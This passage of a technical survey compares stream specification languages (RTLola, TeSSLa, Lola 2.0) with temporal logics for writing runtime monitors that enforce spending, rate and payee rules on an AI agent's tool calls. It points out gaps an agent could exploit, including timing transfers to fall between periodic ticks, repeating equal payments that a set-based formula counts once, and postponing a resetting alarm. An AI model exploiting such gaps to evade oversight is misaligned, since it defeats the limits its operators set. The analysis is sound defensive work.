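- a function f that turns the last summary into the result
- a summary ε for an empty pane, which changes nothing when r combines it with another

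For a count, m maps every value to 1, r is addition, f returns its input unchanged, and ε is 0. For an average, m maps each transfer to the pair (amount, 1), r adds the pairs, and f divides the total amount by the count. At minute 125 the combined pair is (150, 4), so the average is 37.5.

The overall median cannot be computed from the medians of the panes. If one pane contains 1, 2, 9 and the next contains 3, 4, 5, their medians are 2 and 4, and the median of all six values is 3.5. Panes with 2, 2, 2 and 4, 4, 4 have the same two medians, but the overall median is 3. The monitor therefore has to keep the values themselves. Counting different payees has a similar problem. Two panes with one payee each may contain one or two different payees in total, and the monitor needs the names to tell which. Strictly, every aggregate meets the requirement, because a summary could be the full list of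 values, but the memory limit depends on summaries having a fixed size.

The 2017 paper first lists the maximum among the suitable functions, but later lists it among those that must store every event. The first classification is correct, because the maximum of a window is the largest of its panes' maxima. A median also needs only bounded memory if its input stream is periodic, because the window can then contain only a known number of values.

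The price of periodic evaluation is delay. The table below keeps the same starting time and varies only the time between ticks.

| Ticks every | Counts stored | First report of the fourth transfer (minute 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 | minute 121 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | minute 125 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | minute 145 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | never |

With hourly ticks, the monitor counts 3 transfers at minute 115 and 1 at minute 175, so it misses the violation. The four transfers took place from minute 90 to minute 120, so a 60-minute window contains all of them only if it ends between minutes 120 and 150. Ticks less than 30 minutes apart are sure to hit that period. In general, if the first and fourth transfers are d minutes apart, a periodic monitor can detect the violation for only 60 − d minutes. If an agent spreads four transfers over 59 minutes, that leaves one minute.

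The equation for "span" has neither problem, and it stores three numbers. A periodic window is better for sums, or when events come so fast that checking at each one would overload the monitor. Tool calls rarely come that fast. The 2017 experiments also suggest that a memory limit doesn't guarantee low memory use. On 100,000 Amazon video reviews, with separate streams for each product, evaluating at every arrival took 3.16 seconds and 89 MB. Evaluating once every 1,000 seconds of recorded time took 190 seconds and 727 MB, and shorter intervals used even more memory.

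Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Stream runtime verification of real-time event-streams with the Striver Language*, argue that RTLola in its 2017 form cannot express a rule such as "no more than k events in any window of 3 s", because the rule needs output at moments that are neither ticks nor input events. R2 has the same form, yet "span" detects every violation of it. The number of events in a trailing window can only rise when an event arrives, so checking at arrivals is enough for an upper limit. Their objection does apply when the number falls. Just after minute 160, the transfer at minute 100 leaves the window, only two transfers remain and the agent may send money again, but no event marks that moment. A lower limit, such as at least one status report per hour, has the same difficulty, because the violation happens while nothing arrives.

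### TeSSLa's operators

TeSSLa can create events at such moments. *TeSSLa* (Convent, Hungerecker and colleagues, 2018) defines the language from six operators. A TeSSLa stream is a list of values with increasing timestamps, and two streams need not have events at the same times.

| Operator | Resulting stream |
|---|---|
| nil | no events at all |
| unit | one event at time 0, with no data |
| lift(f)(x, y) | f applied to the current values whenever x or y has an event; f also covers the case where one is missing |
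| time(x) | the timestamp of each event of x, in place of its value |
| last(x, y) | at each event of y, the value of the latest earlier event of x |
| delay(d, r) | an event once the time given by d has passed, unless an event of r resets the timer first |

Everything else is an abbreviation. For instance, merge(x, y) lifts a function that returns the value from x if there is one and the value from y otherwise. A constant such as 0 is a stream with a single event at time 0. Together with last, this is enough for a counter:

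```
count := merge(last(count, transfer) + 1, 0)
```

At time 0, `last` has no earlier value, so `merge` takes the 0. At minute 10 the first transfer arrives, `last` returns 0, and `count` becomes 1. `count` reaches 7 at minute 200. The equation can refer to the stream it defines because `last` uses only strictly earlier events.

The same equation miscounts the lookups. The first lookup happens at time 0, when "count" has no earlier value, so merge again takes the 0 and the lookup isn't counted. After the second lookup, "count" is 1 instead of 2. An author can avoid this by starting the clock a little before the first event.

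TeSSLa's test for sound equations is simpler than Lola's because no TeSSLa operator refers to later events. The test requires every cycle in the dependency graph to pass through the first argument of a `last` or `delay` operator. Convent and colleagues prove that equations meeting this requirement have exactly one solution.

R2 uses the same idea as in RTLola, with a chain of last operators in place of the offset:

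```
t0 := time(transfer)
t1 := last(t0, transfer)
t2 := last(t1, transfer)
t3 := last(t2, transfer)
broken := t0 - t3 <= 60
```

At each transfer, t1, t2 and t3 are the times of the three previous transfers, most recent first. At the first three transfers t3 has no value, so neither does "broken", and the rule needs no artificial default. At minutes 100, 110, 120 and 200 the differences from t3 are 90, 90, 30 and 100, so "broken" is true only at minute 120.

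Subtraction in TeSSLa uses the latest known value of each stream and produces a new result whenever either one changes. In RTLola, the rule writer has to request this behaviour with `hold`. The rule about the age of the last lookup would therefore work in TeSSLa as first written, `sent - looked`, and could not end up empty by accident. But a reader cannot tell from the text of a TeSSLa rule that one of the values may be hours old.

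If all values have a fixed size, a TeSSLa monitor needs one memory cell for each `last` and each `delay`, so R2 needs three cells. The core language has no window operator. To compute a sum over the last hour, an author can keep a list of recent transfers in a stream and remove the old ones at each step, but the list grows with the number of transfers in the hour. The author could also build panes by hand.

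### Alarms when nothing happens

Suppose an operator wants to know when the agent has made no tool call for more than 60 minutes, since it may be stuck. Let the stream "call" have an event for each of the nine calls. Convent and colleagues show two ways to write this kind of rule:

```
late  := time(call) - last(time(call), call) > 60
alarm := delay(const(60)(call), call)
```

The stream "late" compares the time of each call with that of the one before. It becomes true at minutes 90 and 200, after gaps of 70 and 80 minutes, when the agent is already active again. In the second equation, const(60)(call) is a stream with the value 60 at every call, so each call cancels the old timer and starts a new one of 60 minutes. The stream "alarm" has events at minutes 80 and 180, while the agent is still silent, and another at minute 260 if no call comes after minute 200.

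A delay can also feed itself. The equation

```
period := merge(const(5)(delay(period, unit)), 5)
```

has an event every 5 time units forever, which gives TeSSLa the equivalent of RTLola's periodic streams.

RTLola's tutorial handles deadlines by creating a stream while the monitor runs. An event creates the stream and starts its clock. At the clock's first tick, the monitor checks whether the required condition holds and then deletes the stream. This lets newer versions of RTLola produce output at times that follow no fixed schedule, which the 2017 version could not do.

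The two kinds of timer behave differently when deadlines overlap. Say each transfer needs a confirmation within 15 minutes, and the transfers at minutes 90, 100, 110 and 120 never get one. In RTLola, the transfer at minute 90 starts a timer that raises an alarm at minute 105. The transfer at minute 100 starts nothing, because the stream already exists. The next timer runs from minute 110 to minute 125. In TeSSLa, if transfers reset the delay, each one cancels the previous deadline and the only alarm comes at minute 135. An agent that kept sending money every ten minutes would postpone the alarm indefinitely. Reporting all four missing confirmations requires a separate timer for each transfer. RTLola supports this with parameterized streams, which can also keep one total per payee. These streams are the subject of *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and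 Kohn, 2026).

Striver, a language by Gorostiaga and Sánchez, refers to moments in time explicitly. The expression x<<t gives the time of the latest event of x before t, and x(<t, 0) gives that event's value, or 0 if there is none. Each Striver stream has one expression for when it may have an event and another for the event's value. Gorostiaga and Sánchez show that, under some assumptions, Striver can define every TeSSLa operator this way.

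### What TeSSLa can express

Convent and colleagues also determine exactly which functions from input streams to output streams TeSSLa can define. Without delay, it can define a function if and only if the function has these properties:

- It is monotonic and continuous. More input can only extend the output, never change what the monitor has already reported, and the output for an infinite run follows from the outputs for its finite beginnings.
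- It is timestamp conservative, which means that output events occur only at times when some input event occurs. (Constants, with their event at time 0, are a small exception that the paper passes over.)
- It is future independent. The output up to any time t depends only on the input up to t.

Delay removes the need for the second property, timestamp conservatism, but the other two are still required. All four payments rules have all three properties, since each violation happens at a transfer and depends only on earlier events. The alarm for a silent agent is not timestamp conservative, so it needs delay.

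Some Lola specifications belong to neither class. The stream from the previous section that marks every transfer followed by a revocation is not future independent, because its value at minute 10 may depend on an event at minute 200. A TeSSLa monitor can report such a transfer only once the revocation arrives. It also cannot detect the last event of a trace, which Lola does with a forward offset and a default. In TeSSLa, a rule that every search must be followed by a citation before the session ends therefore needs an input event that marks the end of the session.

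The theorem says less about how easy a rule is to write. Its proof puts the whole monitor into one function f, which takes the old memory state, the current inputs and the time, and returns the new state:

```
m := lift(f)(last(m, t), x1, ..., xk, t)
```

Here t is the stream of all input timestamps. The function f can be any function, and the state can be as large as necessary. So the result concerns when a stream may have events and what those events may depend on. A rule that TeSSLa can express in this sense may still be long or need unlimited memory.

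For specifications with delay, the proof adds a second function that calculates when the monitor should next wake up. One timer is enough, so any specification with several delays has an equivalent with only one delay. Another theorem shows that a specification without delay can check the output of one with delay if it also receives that output as input. An auditor whose log contains both the agent's calls and the monitor's alarms could therefore check that each alarm came at the right time, without running any timers.

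Delay also allows specifications that never get past a certain moment. For example, a timer that waits 30 minutes, then 15, then 7.5 and so on produces infinitely many events within an hour. No program can detect this for every timer function, and Convent and colleagues chose to allow such specifications rather than restrict the language further. They also identify fragments of TeSSLa for which a program can decide, for example, whether two specifications are equivalent.

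Both languages have working tools. *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that analyses a specification before it runs, builds the monitor automatically and connects it to other software through a configurable interface. RTLola specifications run in an interpreter or compile to software and to hardware circuits. TeSSLa has an interpreter, compilers that produce Scala and Rust programs, and a version for special event-processing hardware. The Scala and Rust versions support lists, sets and maps, which a window over recent transfers would need, but the hardware version supports them only partly. The StreamLAB implementation of RTLola processed 432,961 events from a drone flight in 0.67 seconds, or about 1.5 microseconds per event, using 16 MB of memory.

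## Are budgets and counters easier to write as equations than as formulas?

Budgets and counters are much easier to write as stream equations than as LTL formulas, but the advantage over MFOTL with aggregation operators is far smaller. As equations, R1 takes two lines and R2 takes three, and setting a new limit means changing one number. A formula for the same rule may take one line or thousands of cases, depending on the logic. LTL has no numbers. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds to LTL's operators, but no variables or arithmetic. MFOTL with aggregation operators has variables, sums and counts.

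### Counting calls in LTL

LTL can count up to a fixed limit by nesting. Let "earlier φ" be short for "previous once φ", which holds if φ held at some event before the current one. A limit of three transfers per session is then:

```
always not (transfer and earlier (transfer and earlier (transfer and earlier transfer)))
```

The part after "not" describes four transfers at four different events. It uses "earlier" rather than plain "once" because "once" includes the present, which would let a single transfer satisfy all four parts. On the payments trace, the formula first fails at minute 100, when the agent makes its fourth transfer.

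A temporal logic formula that limits an agent to k transfers needs k + 1 copies of "transfer", so a limit of 200 needs 201. A stream monitor compares a transfer counter with the limit, so only a constant changes when the limit does.

A short program could generate the long formula, but a reviewer would have to count brackets to tell a limit of 200 from a limit of 199. *Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet) avoids the repetition by extending the logic so that a formula can express how many steps of a run satisfy a condition.

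### Adding up amounts in LTL

R1 is harder because the monitor has to add amounts of different sizes. In LTL, each amount needs its own basic statement, such as pay(1) or pay(2).

If amounts are whole numbers, a finite automaton can check the rule. This is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as events arrive. The smallest one that works has the 502 states mentioned earlier, one for each total plus "over the limit". If one state represented both 350 and 470, the automaton would return the same result for a transfer of 150 after either total, even though that transfer is allowed after 350 and violates the rule after 470. The same argument applies to any two totals, using the transfer that brings the smaller one to exactly 500.

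With amounts in cents, the automaton needs 50,002 states. A computer can store the current state in 16 bits, so memory is no obstacle. The difficulty lies in writing the rule down. One way to do it in LTL is to define a formula atleast(s) for each s from 1 to 501, which holds when the total so far is s or more:

```
atleast(1) = once pay(1 or more)
atleast(2) = once (pay(2 or more) or (pay(1) and previous atleast(1)))
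atleast(3) = once (pay(3 or more) or (pay(2) and previous atleast(1))
                                  or (pay(1) and previous atleast(2)))
```

R1 is then "always not atleast(501)". The 501 definitions contain 125,751 cases in total. Plain LTL has no named definitions, so they would have to be written out in full, giving a formula with 2^501 − 1 payment statements. A shorter formula may well exist, but in the stream equation for R1, only the limit changes when amounts are in cents instead of whole units.

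### Counts with no fixed limit

Some rules, such as "refunds never outnumber payments", compare two counts that have no maximum. No finite automaton can check the refund rule on runs of every length. Suppose an automaton with m states could, and consider m + 1 runs that begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m payments. There are more runs than states, so after the payments two of the runs must leave the automaton in the same state, say those with i and j payments, where i is smaller than j. If j refunds follow in both, the run with j payments obeys the rule and the run with i payments breaks it, but the automaton gives both the same verdict.

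Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, so no LTL formula can express the rule either. A single integer stream is enough, as it was for the earlier rule that each approval covers only one payment. The stream holds the number of payments minus the number of refunds, and the trigger fires when this value drops below 0.

One integer can even record the order of nested steps. D’Angelo and colleagues use it as a stack of zeros and ones: doubling the number and adding a digit puts that digit on top, and halving the number removes it. With 0 for an open file and 1 for an open account, a monitor could check that an agent always closes whatever it opened last. (The number should start at 1, or zeros at the bottom of the stack would vanish.)

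These results matter less for agents than they may seem to. If a session can have at most 1,000 calls, the difference never exceeds 1,000, and an automaton with 1,002 states is enough. The automaton's description grows with the permitted session length, while the stream equation stays the same.

Temporal logics can also do this if they include arithmetic. *Counting CTL* expresses the rule "the number of receive events cannot exceed the number of send events" as a formula about the difference between two counts. CTL is a relative of LTL that describes the different ways a run might continue.

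### R2 in metric temporal logic

R2 has a small fixed limit, so nesting looks promising. In MTL, "earlier" can carry a time bound, and "earlier[0,60] φ" means that φ held at an earlier event at most 60 minutes ago. An author might write R2 like this:

```
always not (transfer and earlier[0,60] (transfer and
            earlier[0,60] (transfer and earlier[0,60] transfer)))
```

This formula gives the right answer on the payments trace, where it is violated only at minute 120. It is still the wrong rule, because each 60-minute interval starts from a different transfer, so the formula limits each of the three gaps between transfers rather than their sum. Four transfers spread over as much as 180 minutes can therefore violate it. Bounds of 20 minutes would keep the sum within an hour, but the formula would then miss any burst with a gap longer than 20 minutes.

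| Transfers at minutes | Most in any 60 minutes | R2 | Bounds of 60 | Bounds of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 110, 120 | 4 | broken | violation | violation |
| 0, 50, 100, 150 | 2 | kept | violation (wrong) | none |
| 0, 5, 10, 55 | 4 | broken | violation | none (wrong) |

If timestamps are whole minutes, the author can list every way to divide 60 minutes into three gaps, such as 20, 20 and 20 or 5, 5 and 50. A formula with one case for each division is correct, but it needs 1,891 cases. With timestamps in seconds, it needs 6,485,401.

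No such list exists if timestamps can be any real number. Amir Pnueli was also the first to notice that timed logics seemed unable to count events within an interval. In *When Do You Start Counting?*, Ho and Madnani (2024) give the example "at most k context switches in every M time units", which has the same form as R2. They recall that MITL, a version of MTL that does not allow constraints such as "exactly 60 minutes later", cannot express this rule.

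A time bound makes counting hard to express in temporal logic. *Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time* notes that "until" and "since" can express "at least n events in the future" for every n. But if the events must fall within the next time unit, no family of operators of limited complexity can express this for every n.

However, MTL can express these counts on event traces that fit within a fixed length of time, according to *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018). Many agent sessions meet this condition. If sessions always end within eight hours, for example, some MTL formula expresses R2 correctly, though that formula may be long.

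### Counting operators

Logicians have repaired MTL by adding an operator that counts inside one interval, measured from one event. Madnani, Krishna and Pandya (2015), in *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting*, define an operator C. In plain text, C[0,60]≥4 φ means that φ holds at four or more events from now until 60 minutes from now. R2 becomes:

```
always not C[0,60]≥4 transfer
```

This formula counts transfers over the following hour. It fails at minute 90, because the hour starting then contains four transfers, but a monitor can only detect the failure at minute 120. Ho and Madnani also define a version that counts over the preceding hour, which fails at minute 120 itself. In both versions the limit is a number, as in the stream equation.

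Madnani and colleagues prove that adding C to MTL with future operators makes it more expressive. Their proof uses a game on two traces, in which one player tries to show that the traces differ and the other tries to match every move. Each round corresponds to one level of nesting in a formula. For any number of rounds, they construct two traces on which the second player can match every move, although only one trace has two events between one and two time units from the start. So no formula without C and with that many levels of nesting can distinguish the two traces, but a formula with C can.

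Hunter (2012) proved in *The expressiveness of MTL with counting* that MTL with past operators and counting can express everything first-order logic can express about the order of events and distances of one time unit.

Counting is still hard to get right when the interval doesn't start at the current event, as in a rule about the number of transfers made between one and two hours ago. Ho and Madnani show that an equivalence proposed in earlier work for this kind of count is wrong, and that the correct translation is more complicated because there may be no event exactly one hour ago from which to start counting. With numeric streams, we can subtract the number of transfers in the last 60 minutes from the number in the last 120.

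MFOTL can also count without a special operator, provided that each call has its own number. With transfer(i) for "call number i is a transfer", this condition describes a violation of R2:

```
transfer(i) AND ONCE[0,60] transfer(j) AND ONCE[0,60] transfer(k)
            AND ONCE[0,60] transfer(l) AND i > j AND j > k AND k > l
```

All three intervals now start from the current transfer, so the formula measures the right hour. But the formula gets longer as the limit increases, as in LTL. None of these methods helps with R1, because R1 requires adding up money and these methods count events.

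### R1 and R2 with SUM and CNT

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extend MFOTL with operators modelled on the database language SQL, among them SUM, CNT (count), AVG, MIN and MAX. Their first example is a withdrawal limit like the one in the MonPoly paper, here with a window of 31 days:

```
ALWAYS FORALL u, s.  [SUM_a a. ONCE[0,31) withdraw(u, a)](s; u)  IMPLIES  s <= 10000
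```

The expression ONCE[0,31) withdraw(u, a) collects the withdrawals of the last 31 days. SUM adds the amounts a separately for each user u and names the result s.

R1 and R2 follow the same pattern. Here they are in the notation of the MonPoly monitor, which takes the condition for a violation. Each transfer carries a call number i, a payee p and an amount a:

```
R1:  (s <- SUM a (ONCE transfer(i, p, a))) AND s > 500
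R2:  (c <- CNT i (ONCE[0,60] transfer(i, p, a))) AND c > 3
```

At minute 200, s is 501. At minute 120, c is 4. Each rule takes one line, and a new limit changes one number.

| Part of the rule | MFOTL with aggregation | Stream equations |
|---|---|---|
| R1: payments that count | ONCE with no time bound | every value of "amount" |
| R1: how they combine | s <- SUM a | total = total[-1, 0] + amount |
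| R1: total before any payment | 0, by the definition of SUM | 0, the default in the offset |
| R1: limit | s > 500 | total > 500 |
| R2: time window | ONCE[0,60] | sent - sent.offset(by: -3) <= 60 |
| R2: limit | c > 3 | the −3 in the offset |
| Two equal payments | separate only if i differs | always separate |

For R2, the formula is arguably clearer than the equation. The formula counts transfers and compares the count with 3, as the English rule does. The equation compares two timestamps, and a reader has to work out why that is equivalent. RTLola's version with `aggregate(over: 3600s, using: count)` is closer to the formula, but it runs on a fixed schedule and can report late.

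The last row of the table can lead to a serious mistake. A formula in this logic describes a set of values, and a set contains each item only once. In an example from Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 on day 5 and another 3 on day 8. Without extra information to tell the two withdrawals of 3 apart, the formula counts them as one and gives 12 instead of 15. If R1 used transfer(p, a) without the call number, an agent could send 200 to payee A a thousand times and the total would stay at 200. This mistake would not show up in the payments trace, because no payee in it receives the same amount twice.

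Basin and colleagues fix their formulas by adding the timestamp to each withdrawal. Two equal withdrawals with the same timestamp still merge, so if an agent makes several calls at once, each call needs its own number. Basin and colleagues also considered letting the logic keep duplicates, as SQL does, but it is unclear what "or" and "not" should then mean. A payment that satisfies both sides of an "or" might count once or twice, and either choice breaks some ordinary laws of logic.

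Kekatos and colleagues ran a rule of R2's type through MonPoly, with a sequence number to distinguish the calls. The rule allows an agent to operate any one device at most twice in six hours. On a log with three calls at hours 0, 2 and 5, the monitor reported a violation at hour 5 and none for later calls that were further apart. They had to write this log themselves because AgentDojo and the two other collections of recorded agent runs they studied contain no timestamps, which are needed to test a rate limit.

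A MonPoly monitor usually has to store more than a stream monitor. Basin and colleagues describe a shortcut that updates a running sum when a payment enters or leaves the window, but the monitor still stores the payments to know when they leave. For R1, which has no window, MonPoly stores a thousand entries after a thousand transfers, while Lola stores one number. A thousand entries take little memory for an agent session. On artificial logs of 500 users who each made about five withdrawals a day, MonPoly checked 2,000 days against the $10,000 rule in 48 seconds, or about 10 microseconds per withdrawal. It used less than 50 MB for each of the six fraud rules in the study.

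Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2019), in *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties*, call expressiveness "a major drawback" of temporal logics, because realistic rules need arithmetic. The criticism is fair for LTL and MTL. It doesn't apply to R1 and R2 in MFOTL with aggregation, and even the rule about refunds takes only one formula there:

```
(r <- CNT i (ONCE refund(i))) AND (q <- CNT j (ONCE payment(j))) AND r > q
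```

Basin and colleagues do something similar in a rule that compares all of a user's withdrawals with all of the user's deposits.

### Budgets that change during a run

Real budgets often start again, for example when a user approves a new allowance. In the stream version, the author adds a condition to the running total:

```
total = (if reset then 0 else total[-1, 0]) + amount
```

If the reset comes with the event at minute 100 of the payments trace, the totals from there on are 10, 25, 30 and 31, and R1 never breaks. The formula needs an equally small change, from ONCE to SINCE:

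```
(s <- SUM a ((NOT reset()) SINCE transfer(i, p, a))) AND s > 500
```

A transfer now counts only if no reset has happened after it. Meyer's counting logic handles resets similarly. For the rule that a cash machine must not pay out after three errors in one session, the formula checks for a stretch with at least three errors and no resets.

A limit may itself change. One of the fraud rules in Basin and colleagues' study lets users set their own. As an equation, the current limit is the new one if the user has just set it, and otherwise the previous one:

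```
limit = if limit_set then new_limit else limit[-1, 500]
trigger total > limit
```

The formula has to find the latest limit, which is the l for which "newlimit(l)" once held and no other limit has come since:

```
(s <- SUM a (ONCE transfer(i, p, a)))
  AND ((NOT EXISTS m. newlimit(m)) SINCE newlimit(l)) AND s > l
```

Both versions work, but the equation is easier to follow and includes a starting limit of 500. The formula requires the trace to contain an event that sets the first limit. Streams also make it easy to build one computed value on another. For example, Baumeister and colleagues count how often a drone's position sensor has been too slow, and they use another count, taken over a window, to determine whether it is too slow. An operator could use the same two steps to suspend an agent after its third breach of R2.

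A formula can be easier to write than an equation when a rule uses an average. Another fraud rule limits the number of "peaks", which are withdrawals of at least twice the user's average over the last 31 days. The formula computes today's average and compares every withdrawal in the window with it. Applied to the whole payments trace at minute 200, it finds two peaks, the transfers of 200 and 150, because both are more than twice the seven transfers' average of about 71.6. A simple stream equation would compare each transfer with the average at the time, and would find no peaks because the early transfers were not unusual when the agent made them.

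These are two different rules, and MFOTL can express either one by placing AVG outside or inside ONCE. A stream specification can express the rule with today's average only if it stores the old amounts in a list, because the average may change after the event.

Equations have their clearest advantage when each new value depends on the previous one in a way that is not a plain sum. D'Angelo and colleagues give a general scheme for this, stat = f(stat[-1, d], v), where the function f combines the old value with the new input v. Consider an agent with an allowance of 100 a day. Unused money carries over, but the agent can never start a day with more than 200. If "new_day" is true at the first event of each day after day 1, and every day has at least one event, the rule is:

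```
available = if new_day then min(left[-1, 100] + 100, 200) else left[-1, 100]
left      = available - amount
trigger left < 0
```

Two agents that each make one payment a day and spend 250 over three days can get different verdicts:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent spends | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| First agent has left | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second agent spends | 0 | 0 | 250 |
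| Second agent has left | 100 | 200 | −50 |

The total spent is therefore not enough to determine the answer. The logic of Basin and colleagues also has no recursive definitions, so a formula, unlike "left", cannot use its own value at the previous event.

A formula for the rule still exists. The amount left on day D is the smallest of several numbers. One is 100 × D minus everything spent so far. The others, one for each day k from day 2 to day D, are 200 + 100 × (D − k) minus everything spent since the start of day k. For the second agent on day 3, these numbers are 50, 50 and −50, and the smallest, −50, is the value in the table. An author could write this with MIN and SUM, but most readers would need a proof before they recognised it as the carry-over rule.

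## How does each style follow an argument from one tool call to a later one?

R3 and R4 depend on who receives the money, and nobody knows the payees' names when writing the rules. A temporal formula handles this with a variable that stands for the same payee wherever it appears. A stream specification has to store the payees from earlier calls. It can keep them in a set or map that is the value of a stream, or create a separate copy of a stream for each payee.

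### One variable in two places

In MonPoly's notation, where each transfer carries a call number i, these formulas describe the violations of R3 and R4:

```
R3:  transfer(i, p, a) AND NOT (ONCE returned(p))
R4:  transfer(i, p, a) AND (s <- SUM b; p (ONCE transfer(j, p, b))) AND s > 300
```

The variable p occurs twice in R3, and a payee violates the rule only if it satisfies both conditions on p. To check this, MonPoly keeps a table of the payees for which "once returned(p)" holds. The table contains A after minute 0, and A and B after minute 5. C is not in the table at minute 100, so MonPoly reports the payment to C.

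In R4, "SUM b; p" adds up the amounts b separately for each payee p. At minute 90 the totals are 320 for A and 150 for B. The first part of the formula restricts the report to the payee of the current transfer. Without it, the monitor would report A again at every later event.

R3 would not work with the negated part alone, because "NOT (ONCE returned(p))" is true of every possible name except A and B, and no monitor can list them all. The transfer solves this by supplying one name to test. *Monitoring Events that Carry Data* (Havelund, Reger and colleagues, 2018) discusses a condition that would guarantee a finite list of answers, namely that the answers do not depend on which values exist in principle. No algorithm can decide whether a formula meets this condition, so monitors accept only formulas of certain forms.

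The table of payees can also keep growing. An LTL monitor needs a fixed amount of memory, but according to *Efficient Runtime Verification of First-Order Temporal Properties*, a monitor for formulas with data may have to store more and more values as the trace gets longer. The paper's tool, DejaVu, uses binary decision diagrams, a compact way to encode large sets.

Tool calls often have nested arguments. A lookup might return a list of ten payees with names and account numbers, which someone then has to turn into ten separate facts of the form returned(p). *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types* (2023) avoids this step by adding records, lists, trees and a small functional programming language to MFOTL. Its monitor reads events directly in JSON, a text format many tools use to exchange data.

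### A set or map as the value of a stream

A Lola stream can carry any type of data, including a set. Pedregal, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2023), in *Retroactive Parametrized Monitoring*, use HLola, which takes its data types from Haskell. One of their examples counts network packets for each destination in a map, which is a table that assigns a value to each key. R3 and R4 can use the same method. If "payee" holds the name in either kind of event, the equations are:

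```
known = if lookup   then insert(payee, known[-1, empty])     else known[-1, empty]
paid  = if transfer then add(payee, amount, paid[-1, empty]) else paid[-1, empty]
trigger transfer and not contains(known, payee)
trigger transfer and get(paid, payee) > 300
```

By minute 100, "known" is the set {A, B} and "paid" is the map {A: 320, B: 150, C: 10}.

The last line may fail at minute 0, when the event is a lookup of A and the map is still empty, so "get" has nothing to return. This causes an error if the monitor evaluates the right side of "and" even when the left side is already false. In *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams*, Baumeister and colleagues warn that the specification's author must make sure every value requested from a map or list is present, or the monitor could fail while running. Here the author could use a version of "get" that returns 0 for an unknown payee.

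Lola's dependency graph also doesn't show that these two collections take up more memory with every new payee. The author has to write any deletions by hand.

TeSSLa can store a set in the same way. None of the six operators that *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019) lists for the language creates a separate stream for each data value. If "looked" and "sent" carry the payee of each lookup and each transfer, R3 becomes:

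```
known := merge(insert(last(known, looked), looked), emptySet)
bad   := not contains(last(known, sent), sent)
```

The clock has to start before the first event, as with the earlier TeSSLa counter. Otherwise `merge` takes the empty set at minute 0 and the monitor never records A, so it wrongly reports the payment to A at minute 10.

### Lola 2.0 and its stream templates

Parameterized streams leave the storage to the monitor. Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *A Stream-based Specification Language for Network Monitoring*, introduced them in 2016 as part of Lola 2.0. The author writes one template, and the monitor makes a copy of it for each data value it meets. Three auxiliary streams control the copies:

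- The invocation stream supplies the values for which the monitor creates copies.
- The extension stream determines when a copy gets its next value.
- The termination stream determines when a copy ends.

In their example of failed logins, a user's first login attempt creates a copy for that user, and only that user's attempts extend it. An offset of −1 inside the copy therefore means the user's previous attempt, regardless of how many other people have tried to log in since.

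The paper is inconsistent about when a copy begins. In its formal definition, a copy starts at the position after its invocation, but its algorithm computes a value at the invocation. Under the definition, R4 would not count the transfer that creates A's copy, so A's total at minute 90 would be 120 instead of 320 and the monitor would miss the violation.

Lola's guarantee of bounded memory does not extend to Lola 2.0, because a run can create an unknown number of stream copies. Limiting the number of copies is not enough if the specification looks ahead, because a user may never log in again, and then the next value in that user's stream never arrives. Faymonville and colleagues therefore guarantee bounded memory only for specifications with a limited number of copies and no forward offsets. Their prototype does not support forward offsets, so it cannot run their login example as written,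 because that equation counts forward to the next successful login.

The Lola 2.0 prototype searched network recordings of 0.9 to 2.4 million packets for connection requests that never received an acknowledgement. Between 53,654 and 146,748 copies of a stream that needs little computation waited for acknowledgements, and only 260 to 869 copies of a second stream examined the suspicious cases. The analysis took about 3 to 4 milliseconds per packet, which is slow for a network but fast enough for an agent. Snort, which matches packets against simpler rules, finished in under a minute but raised 472 to 2,428 alerts per recording. The Lola 2.0 trigger for requests still unacknowledged after 600 packets never fired.

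### R3 and R4 in RTLola

RTLola replaces the three auxiliary streams with three clauses. The `spawn` clause says when to create a copy and for which value. The `eval` clause says when the copy gets a new value and how to compute it, and the `close` clause says when to delete the copy. In the specification below, "found" carries the payee that a lookup returned, while "payee" and "amount" describe a transfer:

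```
input found  : String
input payee  : String
input amount : Int

output known(p)
  spawn with found
  eval when p == found with true

output paid(p)
  spawn with payee
  eval when p == payee
       with paid(p).offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + amount

trigger !known(payee).hold(or: false) "payee never looked up"
trigger paid(payee).hold(or: 0) > 300 "more than 300 to one payee"
```

| Minute | Event | Copies of "known" | Copies of "paid" and their latest values | Report |
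|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lookup returns A | A | none | |
| 5 | lookup returns B | A, B | none | |
| 10 | transfer A 200 | A, B | A: 200 | |
| 20 | transfer B 150 | A, B | A: 200, B: 150 | |
| 90 | transfer A 120 | A, B | A: 320, B: 150 | R4 |
| 100 | transfer C 10 | A, B | A: 320, B: 150, C: 10 | R3 |
| 110 | transfer B 15 | A, B | A: 320, B: 165, C: 10 | |
| 120 | transfer B 5 | A, B | A: 320, B: 170, C: 10 | |
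| 200 | transfer B 1 | A, B | A: 320, B: 171, C: 10 | |

At minute 100 the monitor looks up known(C), which does not exist. The `hold` operator then returns its default, false, and the R3 trigger fires. In RTLola a copy can have a value at the same event that creates it, so the transfer of 200 at minute 10 counts toward A's total.

A copy must be created early enough to receive every event the rule depends on. If "known" had `spawn with payee`, its copies would begin at the first transfer to each payee. A's copy would have missed the lookup at minute 0, and the monitor would report the payment at minute 10. Pedregal and colleagues discuss this problem using a rule of the same form as R3: an agent or user may read or write a file only if someone created it earlier. An ordinary parameterized stream for this rule has to follow every file from its creation, even if nobody ever opens it.

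Their alternative, retroactive parametrization, creates a copy for a file only when someone first reads or writes it. The monitor then calls an external program that searches the log for earlier events involving that file. If a lookup returned an address book of 5,000 payees and the agent paid two of them, a monitor for R3 would need two copies instead of 5,000. The log must stay searchable throughout the run.

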